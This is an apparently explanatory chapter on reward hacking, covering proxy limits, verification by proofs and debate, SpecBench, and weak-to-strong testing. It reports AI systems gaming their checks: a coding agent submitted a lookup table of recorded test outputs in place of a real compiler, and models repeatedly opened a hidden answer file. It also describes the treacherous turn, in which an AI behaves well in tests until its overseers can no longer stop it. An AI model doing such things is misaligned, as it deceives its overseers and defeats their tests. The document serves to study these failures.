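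Similar actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulation of diabetes treatment in which a policy usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy counts the cost of insulin. Over time, these small differences move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two ways of measuring the distance are equivalent.

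They compared the limits in five environments, including the traffic and diabetes simulations. The third was a simulated pandemic, where the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. The fourth was a chatbot, with a large reward model as the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. The fifth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing somewhere that makes them all look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 is better than −2.

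| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

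The agent did worse than the base policy in every environment without a limit, but better in every one with the χ² limit. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the limited agent achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true objective, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The tomato robot did better with the limit than with the true objective as its reward, which is possible only because training on the true objective didn't find a best response.

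These figures are for the strength of limit that worked best for each method. A designer who can't measure the true objective can't choose the strength that way, though the χ² limit on occupancy worked over a wider range of strengths than the limits on actions did. The designer also has to estimate the divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues did by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and using its output as the estimate. Such an estimate could miss behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

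A poor base policy weakens the method further. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used four of the same environments but built their base policies from sources such as a few recorded demonstrations. None of the divergence limits they tried succeeded, because these policies weren't good enough. They did better by comparing runs of the trained agent with runs of the base policy and lowering the proxy reward wherever it had favoured the worse run. This worked even with a random base policy. However, the comparisons were made, with some random errors, by a program that had access to the true objective, whereas a real designer would have to ask people.

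Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption of correlation but ask directly for the worst case. They consider every true objective that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to maximise its result under the least favourable one. If g is the gain in the proxy in standard deviations, the gain in the true objective is at least

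r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This bound is the exact worst case, so no formula that uses only r, g and χ² can guarantee a better outcome. In the traffic example, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14 standard deviations when χ² is 0.25, and lowers the bound on the loss from 0.25 to 0.23 when χ² is 1. Both the old and new bounds are positive exactly when g > √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the new bound doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy that the old one didn't.

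It can still lead training to a different policy. In five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method, higher average reward, and less variation across a wide range of correlations. If the designer knows that the true objective is a weighted sum of certain features, their method can also show which weights would be worst for the policy. None of this helps with behaviour that the base policy never shows, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad that behaviour can be under the least favourable objective.

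### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

The KL divergence between a new policy P and a base policy Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where x runs over the possible responses. It averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each response. A response that becomes a billion times as likely contributes only about 21 times its new probability, so the new policy can give very unlikely responses a huge boost at little cost, provided it still uses them rarely.

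*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this makes the limit useless. It treats the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The answer depends on whether the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If it is, then for any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however strict, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

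For example, suppose the base policy produces a response that scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise copies the base policy. This adds about 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. If t is a million, the new policy scores above t once in 100,000 responses, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.0003. If t is a billion, the divergence is about 0.0000004. If the base policy's scores instead exceed t with probability e^(−t), which isn't heavy-tailed, the same change produces a divergence of about 10 when t is large, so a strict limit on the divergence prevents it.

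In both cases, the χ² divergence is large enough to reveal the trick. With a tail of 1/t³ and t at a million, it is about 100 million, because it depends on the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm.

If the proxy is heavy-tailed because of its errors and the true values are light-tailed, the new policy's average true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, though failing to improve on the base policy need not be a disaster. But the same theorem applies to harm. If the base policy's harm is heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy can do enormous expected harm, whereas a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

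Quantilizers can still fail to improve on the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random from the responses that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, a high score is increasingly likely to come from a large error, and the average true value falls back to that of the base policy. If the errors instead have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound.

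Similarly, when errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value as far as the designer likes. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, so this result explains less about real chatbots than it might appear.

They also tested two language reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with both models, and 16,000 responses from a chatbot with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like a bell curve, which is light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. A policy that gave the best text they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot but raise the average score by less than 0.03.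 So the trick didn't work on this reward model with the texts they found. A sample of 30,000 can't rule out an exploit that turns up once in a billion billion responses, and a reward from some other source could have heavier tails.

A designer can remove the danger by capping the reward. If the coding agent can earn at most ten points, producing an exploit once in 100,000 attempts adds at most a ten-thousandth of a point to its average. Even without a cap, training may not find a policy that produces such rare exploits, because many other kinds of policy also score well. Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on how training proceeds.

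### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

The designer can end training early instead of penalising distance from a base policy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space and each reward as a direction, with points further along that direction earning more reward. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along that side. Moving along the side can still increase the proxy reward while reducing the true reward.

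If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is known to be at most θ, a policy moving at an angle φ to the proxy is at most φ + θ away from the direction of the true objective. The true objective is therefore certain to rise as long as φ + θ is less than 90°, or equivalently cos φ > sin θ. The designer can measure cos φ from the proxy alone, by dividing the proxy's gain per unit of distance by the gain per unit from moving straight along the proxy. The designer stops training when this ratio falls below sin θ. If θ is 30°, training continues as long as the proxy rises at least half as fast as it would if the policy could move straight along it.

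The condition resembles the one for correlated proxies. There, the correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two rescaled rewards, √(1 − r²) is the sine, and improvement is certain when the proxy's gain divided by √χ² exceeds that sine. In both cases, the designer compares the proxy's gain with the distance the policy has moved, and needs to know in advance how closely the proxy matches the true objective.

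Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated problems of several kinds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and environments with up to 512 states. In about 30,000 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as training optimized the proxy more strongly in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

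The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any objective within the angle θ might fall, even though most of them would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can end with less true reward than ordinary training would, and recommend it where avoiding a decline is essential. They could compute θ in their tests because they had generated both rewards, but a designer has to estimate it. If the estimate is too high, training only stops sooner than necessary. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the decline may be as bad as with no rule.

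### What limiting the agent costs

An agent with no such limits can need a prohibitive amount of information about the true objective to avoid catastrophe, according to Theorems 1 and 2 of Marklund and colleagues. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about a limited agent. Let P₀ be a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true objective. The limited agent chooses a distribution P over policies that maximises

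λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where λ measures how hard it optimises. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that carries no more than that much information about the true objective, and a λ above zero, such that the agent does better than P₀ on average. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and requires that some of the policies in P₀ can turn out better than others.

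Suppose there are a million policies, all equally likely under P₀. Half of them have a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.2. All but one of the rest have a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.8. The last is an exploit with a proxy reward of 10 and a true value of −1. The average true value depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
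| 2 | −0.99 |

The proxy helps at first because it separates the good half from the bad half. But each policy's probability grows in proportion to e raised to λ times its proxy reward, so by λ = 2 the exploit has nearly all the probability. A designer who doesn't know about the exploit can't tell from the proxy rewards that λ = 1 is safe and λ = 2 is disastrous. Theorem 3 guarantees that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or how large the gain will be.

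Even at λ = 1, the agent falls well short of the 0.8 that the good policies achieve. A quantilizer with q = ½ would get almost 0.8, because it can't make the exploit more than twice as likely. The loss from a limit therefore depends on its form as well as its strength.

Every limit of this kind keeps the agent close to what the base policy might have done, and Marklund and colleagues describe reducing the risk without giving up capability as an open problem. The loss of capability is greatest when the designer wants a solution that nobody has thought of. If the base policy would produce a working solution once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to produce it reliably. At that q, a disaster that the base policy would cause once in a billion attempts could also become certain.

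## Can a less capable designer check a response it could not have found?

A designer who wants a new solution can let the agent search freely and reward only finished work that passes a check. The designer then doesn't have to predict the work. But the check has to be easier than the search and rule out bad answers, including ones the designer never imagined.

Suppose you ask an agent for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If you looked for them yourself by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, you would find them on the 23rd division, when 83 gives 97. If the agent gives you 83 and 97, you can check them with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) uses the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking proposed factors takes a split second but finding them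 is practically impossible.

If the reward is 1 for a correct pair and 0 for anything else, you can't predict from it which numbers the agent will submit. But any submission that earns 1 is correct, whether it came from a strong agent, a weak one or a lucky guess. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, as it does in the theorems about best responses, but the task has to be stated correctly. If you forgot to write "greater than 1", the agent could earn the reward with 1 × 8,051.

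The pair of factors is a certificate, extra information that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem, but people check long proofs slowly and miss errors. Mathematicians can write both a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, which it can do without using the proof's overall strategy.

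On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to hundreds of open problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of equations of the form x − y = b, where numbers wrap around after some large prime p, as on a clock. According to the conjecture, finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some choice of values satisfies 99%. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, although almost no human appeared to have understood any of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, thought the text read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

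Moshkovitz spent the next few weeks studying the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. In a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) reprints in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Moshkovitz describes the innovation as a new code construction. A code here writes a value with so much redundancy that reading a few symbols exposes most errors. Earlier attempts had used two standard codes and got stuck, and the new code avoids both codes' limitations. So the people who knew the problem best had a machine-checked proof from the first day, even though they had not foreseen its central idea and needed weeks to understand it.

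### The check covers only the formal statement

Suppose the designer in the sorting example asks for a program and a Lean proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is easy. The designer also has to require that the output contain exactly the names in the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the proof doesn't show that a colleague will be able to read the program a year later.

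Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with what people meant. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the 42% of results that had a complete Lean certificate. Five physicists later checked the match for another OpenAI result, which puts the Yang–Mills equations behind three of the four fundamental forces on a firm mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that they compared the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, with the original problem. They said of the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Checking the statement still required experts, but they finished in about two weeks.

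When a proof has no formal version in Lean, people have to check the proof itself. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first days after the October release. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs. But more than half of the results lacked them, so three papers picked at random would all lack them about one time in five. The withdrawals are therefore only slight evidence that results with Lean proofs were more reliable.

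### Questioning a powerful prover

Some claims have no obvious certificate, but a designer may still be able to test them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a prover that may have unlimited power. The protocol must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness) and prevent any prover, whatever strategy it uses, from convincing the verifier of a false one except with a small probability (soundness).

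Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised a short example in the 1980s. Suppose an agent says that two computer networks are wired differently, meaning that no relabelling of the machines turns one into the other. If the wiring were the same, the agent could prove it by giving the relabelling. To test the claim that the networks differ, a verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result to the agent, which has to say which network it came from. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

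If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can compare each shuffled network with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so every strategy for guessing the coin is right half the time. The probability of 20 correct answers is then 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The verifier only has to shuffle labels and remember coin flips, so it never has to compare the networks. The designer doesn't have to anticipate the prover's tricks, because the soundness argument covers all of them as long as the prover sees only the messages. An agent that could read the coin flips from the verifier's memory would pass every round, even with two identical networks.

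Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. These problems include planning when the agent sees only part of the state, so a weak verifier could in principle confirm even a claim that no plan in a given environment earns more than 10 points. However, an honest prover may need far more computing power than any real agent has, so a capable agent could be right about its plan and still be unable to prove it.

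### Paying for the right answer

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces the untrustworthy prover with one that wants to be paid. Such a prover may lie, but only to increase its payment (Chen, McCauley and Singh, *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, 2015). The designer can therefore choose a payment that is highest for the correct answer instead of having to catch lies.

For example, suppose a machine has ten switches, and the designer wants to know how many of their 1,024 settings trigger an alarm. The agent reports a count k. The designer then picks one setting at random, tries it, and pays

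1 − (x − k/1024)²

where x is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the squared scoring rule for honest forecasts. The probability that the alarm sounds is the true count divided by 1,024, so the expected payment is highest when k is the true count. With 50 switches there are over a quadrillion settings, and the designer still has to try only one.

*Rational Proofs* shows this for every problem that asks how many candidates pass a quick test. The prover sends only the answer, in a single message. The designer knows that the best response is correct, even without being able to compute it.

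The weakness is that the incentive to be exactly right is tiny. If the true count is 300, reporting 301 reduces the expected payment by 1/1024², less than a millionth. With 50 switches, an error of one reduces it by less than 10⁻³⁰. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* lists small incentives as one of two main barriers to practical use, since an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. The other is that a weak client may be unable to do the verifier's work. A difference of a millionth would be hard to detect in training because the payment varies with the random setting, so the learned response may be a count that is only close to correct. Unlike the verifier of an interactive proof, the designer can't tell from the payment whether the answer was right.

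### Debate between two agents

Most work that designers want from a coding agent is neither a theorem nor a count. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system, the critic, looks for flaws in the first system's answer, and a human judge settles only a small disputed point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge looks up the version and knows which system is right without having read the change.

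But the critic has to be able to find the flaw, and a dishonest debater can make that impossible. Suppose N is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, but the first debater says that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The critic can run a quick test that shows N isn't prime without revealing its factors. So it knows that one of the ten claims is false, but it would have to factor N to say which one. If the critic guesses, and the first debater splits the chosen interval into ten again each round, the critic has one chance in 100,000 of guessing correctly for five rounds in a row. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also arose unplanned in earlier experiments on debate.

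In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic becomes an estimator that only has to give probabilities for them. The prover then chooses which subclaim to examine next and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high. In the next round, the estimator gives new probabilities, and the protocol settles the bet by comparing the old probability with what the new ones imply. The prover gains the difference if it bet correctly and loses the same amount if it didn't. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

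In the factoring example, the estimator can say that each interval has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't profit on average by betting against this estimate. Suppose it picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the interval has no factor and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing.

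The main theorem gives a guarantee for each debater. An honest prover can earn an average payment of at least some amount G on nearly all questions, however much computing power the estimator has. For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payment to G times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 70% of the time therefore averages at most slightly more than 0.7G. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are but grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round. Part of that factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must use only a few per round.

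The honest prover's guarantee assumes that it knows the answers to all the subclaims in its argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability ¼ and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on every one of 100 steps, a single error at a random step means each step is wrong with probability 1% and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

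Stability matters because G shrinks as ρ grows. With d rounds after the first, G is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose the debate, in which case the protocol rejects a correct answer. The limit on dishonest provers doesn't need stability, so instability doesn't weaken the protection against wrong answers. A mathematical proof usually needs every step to be correct, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

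The first version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, all credited as authors on the July 2026 version, found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem concerns averages, so the judge can still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find one. It also doesn't protect against systematic mistakes by human judges, because human judgement settles the last round.

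### Claims with no short proof

A critic helps most with claims that are easy to disprove and hard to prove, such as the claim that a picture contains no hidden message. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain one. The overseer therefore has to score both kinds equally, which gives the agent no reason to avoid hidden messages. A critic who knows of a message can prove it is there by showing how to decode it, but an agent that drew a picture without one has no comparable proof.

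The entry also describes an agent that submits part of a Sudoku solution. Even an overseer who is better at Sudoku may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution, because the overseer's own solutions may differ from the agent's. One reader pointed out that this case is easier, since the agent can justify its answer by showing the full grid. The designer should ask for the grid as well, just as someone who wants a theorem should ask for its proof.

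Software security is like the cat pictures. An attacker can show that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but to show that it has none, the programmer would have to rule out every possible attack. If a critic searches for holes and finds none, that is some evidence that the program is secure, but its strength depends on the critic's skill. If the agent that wrote the program is much more capable than the critic, the critic may find nothing in a program full of holes.

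### When agents optimise the check

Without a certificate, designers usually settle for a partial check, such as a test suite, and the agent then searches for whatever passes it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the result on 30 programming tasks, which range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines.

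For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average. It can run these as often as it likes while it revises its program. Each one tests a single feature. Zhao and colleagues then run a second set that the agent never sees, 93 tests on average, which combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a held-out test may ask for all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets. The measure of reward hacking is the gap:

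gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, so these scores hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For instance, the coding agent Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out scores under each of three methods for choosing which draft to improve. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated them.

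One of the largest gaps came from an agent that used a stored table, like the one in the sorting example. Asked to write a C compiler, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and recorded their outputs. It then submitted a 2,900-line table that matched each test program and printed the recorded output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected drafts by their visible score, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table.

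Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a query combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although an agent that tried and failed to build a working database could produce the same gap. The remedy for that agent may differ, because catching its failure won't by itself teach it to combine the features.

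One response is to make the visible tests more like the held-out ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They attribute the compiler's rise to conflicting demands from the larger set of tests. More tests helped when the agent could already write the program and only needed a reason to do so.

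The held-out tests are also finite, so a program that passes all of them may still be wrong. They were informative partly because no agent had used them to choose between drafts. A designer who started rewarding agents for passing them would need a new hidden set to check whether the programs worked.

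## What does a test on a weaker learner show about a stronger one?

A designer can test a reward by first training a weaker learner on it and seeing what it learns to do. If the learner behaves well, the designer gives the same reward to a more capable agent. This saves money and limits the damage from mistakes, but the more capable agent may find behaviour that the weaker learner could not find.

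### More options can help or hurt

Suppose the stronger learner can reach every policy in the weaker learner's set Π₁ and some others too, so that its own set Π₂ contains Π₁. Then

highest V(π, R) in Π₂ ≥ highest V(π, R) in Π₁

because the best policy in Π₁ is still available. No such inequality holds for the true value V(π, R*), since each learner picks its policy by R alone. For example:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True value | Who can reach it |
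|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | Both learners |
| Honest | 8 | 8 | Both learners |
| Exploit | 10 | −5 | Stronger learner only |

The weaker learner's best response is the honest policy, which is worth 8 to the designer. The proxy agrees perfectly with the true objective on both policies this learner can reach, so the test doesn't reveal the proxy's flaw. The stronger learner's best response is the exploit, which raises the proxy score to 10 but lowers the true value to −5, a worse result for the designer than having no agent.

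A still more capable learner might do well again if it can also reach a thorough policy that scores 12 on both measures. From the weakest learner to the strongest, the proxy score would then rise from 8 to 10 to 12, while the true value would go from 8 to −5 to 12. A designer who tested only the middle learner would reject a reward that works well for the other two.

If the stronger learner scores higher on the proxy than the weaker learner's best response, it must be following a policy outside Π₁, the set of policies the weaker learner can follow. The designer can't have seen that policy in the test. This would be harmless if the proxy were unhackable, but unhackable proxies hardly ever exist when the agent can act at random.

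### Exploits the weaker learner is unlikely to find

In practice the line between the two sets is blurred. A weaker learner can often carry out an exploit but is unlikely to stumble on it. If each try finds the exploit with probability p, independently of the others, then n tries find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the weaker learner finds an exploit once per million tries. In a training run of 100,000 tries, it has about a 9.5% chance of finding the exploit. If the stronger learner finds it once per thousand tries, the chance of missing it in a run of the same length is below one in 10⁴³.

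Longer training, like greater ability, makes a learner more likely to find an exploit. If the weaker learner has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the exploit on each try, it has a 99.995% chance of finding it within ten million tries. A short test of a weak learner is therefore less likely to reveal an exploit than the real run, both because the test is shorter and because the learner is less able. If 100,000 tries turn up nothing, the designer can be 95% confident that this learner finds an exploit less than about three times per 100,000 tries, but that limit doesn't apply to other learners.

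An agent that discovers an exploit once may keep using it, because the reward makes the exploit more likely. A model that remembers its earlier attempts can show the same pattern even without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid a file with the answer to the word-guessing game Wordle where language models could find it, and had each model play ten games in a row with a record of the earlier ones. Two of the five models never opened the file in this set-up. The other three nearly always opened it again once they had done so, but they often played several games first, so a test of one or two games would have missed much of this behaviour.

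### Context disasters

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes cases where an AI behaves well during development, but the same design does harm once the AI is more capable or less confined. The entry compares this to drawing balls from barrels. After random draws from one barrel, you can use statistics to predict further draws from it, but you can't predict draws from a different barrel unless you have some reason to think the two are alike. The entry accepts that weak and strong AIs may be alike in some respects, so the dispute is about which properties of a weak AI carry over.

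Results from a weaker learner may not carry over to a stronger one, in part because the stronger one has more policies to choose from, as in the three-policy example. The entry illustrates this with a version of the smile-producing AI described earlier. At first, the AI can make people smile only by performing its tasks well. Later it learns that tickling people also works, and the programmers change its goal to rule that out. After more reading, it learns about heroin, which is another way to produce smiles.

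By then the AI may also understand its programmers well enough to predict that they would change its goal again. It can produce more smiles in the long run by behaving well in tests until the programmers can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

Third, some part of the AI may work differently when it has more computing power. Suppose an AI gives each explanation of the world a probability based on how simple the explanation is. With little computing power, it considers only ordinary explanations and acts sensibly. With more, it also considers strange ones in which its choices have enormous effects, and these may dominate its decisions even though their probabilities are tiny.

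The philosopher John Danaher stated the opposing view as the "safety test objection", which holds that engineers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. Yudkowsky replied with a story in which someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Repeatedly asking the person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday shouldn't reassure you, because a con man would be about as likely to hand them over as an honest person. Danaher worried that on this view no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees about outward behaviour over a short period, but thinks other evidence could help, such as a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that would include its first intention to hide them.

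The con man story applies only if the AI under test understands the test and has a reason to pass it. A weaker learner that has just failed to find an exploit isn't hiding anything, so its good behaviour is some evidence in the reward's favour, though it may be very weak evidence. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward has an exploit that the weaker learner would find once per million tries. The probability that it makes 100,000 tries without finding the exploit is 90.5% if the exploit exists and 100% if it doesn't, so that result lowers the chance that the exploit exists only to 47.5%. If the weaker learner would find it once per thousand tries, the same result would practically rule it out.

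### Highways, insulin and an arcade game

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the founding experiments on how reward hacking changes with capability. They used versions of the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations described earlier, and the arcade game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. They wrote nine proxy rewards across these four environments, trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the resulting policies by the true objective. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

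As the networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, it dropped sharply in a phase transition, when networks past some size learned a different kind of behaviour.

One of the four was average speed, the stand-in for short commutes that led self-driving cars to block the on-ramps in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic a little. Only the larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp.

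When the reward is average speed, keeping a car stopped on the ramp can raise the reward even though the average travel time gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 cars and one is on the ramp. If it merges, everyone drives at 72 km/h and takes 50 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 80 km/h and take 45 seconds, and the average speed over all 20 rises to 76 km/h. But if the stopped car eventually takes ten minutes to travel the kilometre, including the wait, the average time rises to about 73 seconds.

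A designer who trained only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging sensibly, with no sign that a larger network would park a car on the ramp. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every case of reward hacking. A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards isn't enough to rule it out either. They measured this correlation on runs of both early-training and fully trained policies. It was positive in every environment they tested except the one with the ramp, and often high, even where the true reward fell.

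In two of the five cases, it is debatable whether the larger networks did worse. The pandemic proxy counted health and economic costs but ignored political ones. Larger networks brought in restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true objective includes the anger that early restrictions may cause. The diabetes proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved, but many patients would still prefer the safer treatment.

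Greater ability also helped in some cases. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving long and shooting little, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points as they passed checkpoints, so the true reward rose with the proxy. A few agents instead earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing, because they found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on.

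Model size is only one measure of capability. Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did no worse under this proxy, but when Pan and colleagues trained one agent for longer on a proxy of this kind, the true reward rose and then fell. So a designer who had compared small and large networks could still have been surprised by a longer run.

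They also tested whether a weaker policy could serve as a reference for detecting harmful behaviour in a stronger one. For each of five tasks, they took a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably and measured how much other networks' action choices differed from its own. A good detector would give harmful policies larger differences than acceptable ones. Guessing would get this ordering right 50% of the time, and each of the three detectors they report got it right less than 60% of the time on at least one task. On the pandemic task, one detector was right 88% of the time and another only 45%.

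### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can stop working with a new learner even if that learner is no more capable. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means training an agent, looking at the result, adjusting the reward and trying again. They suspected that this process produces rewards that suit the particular learner used in the trials.

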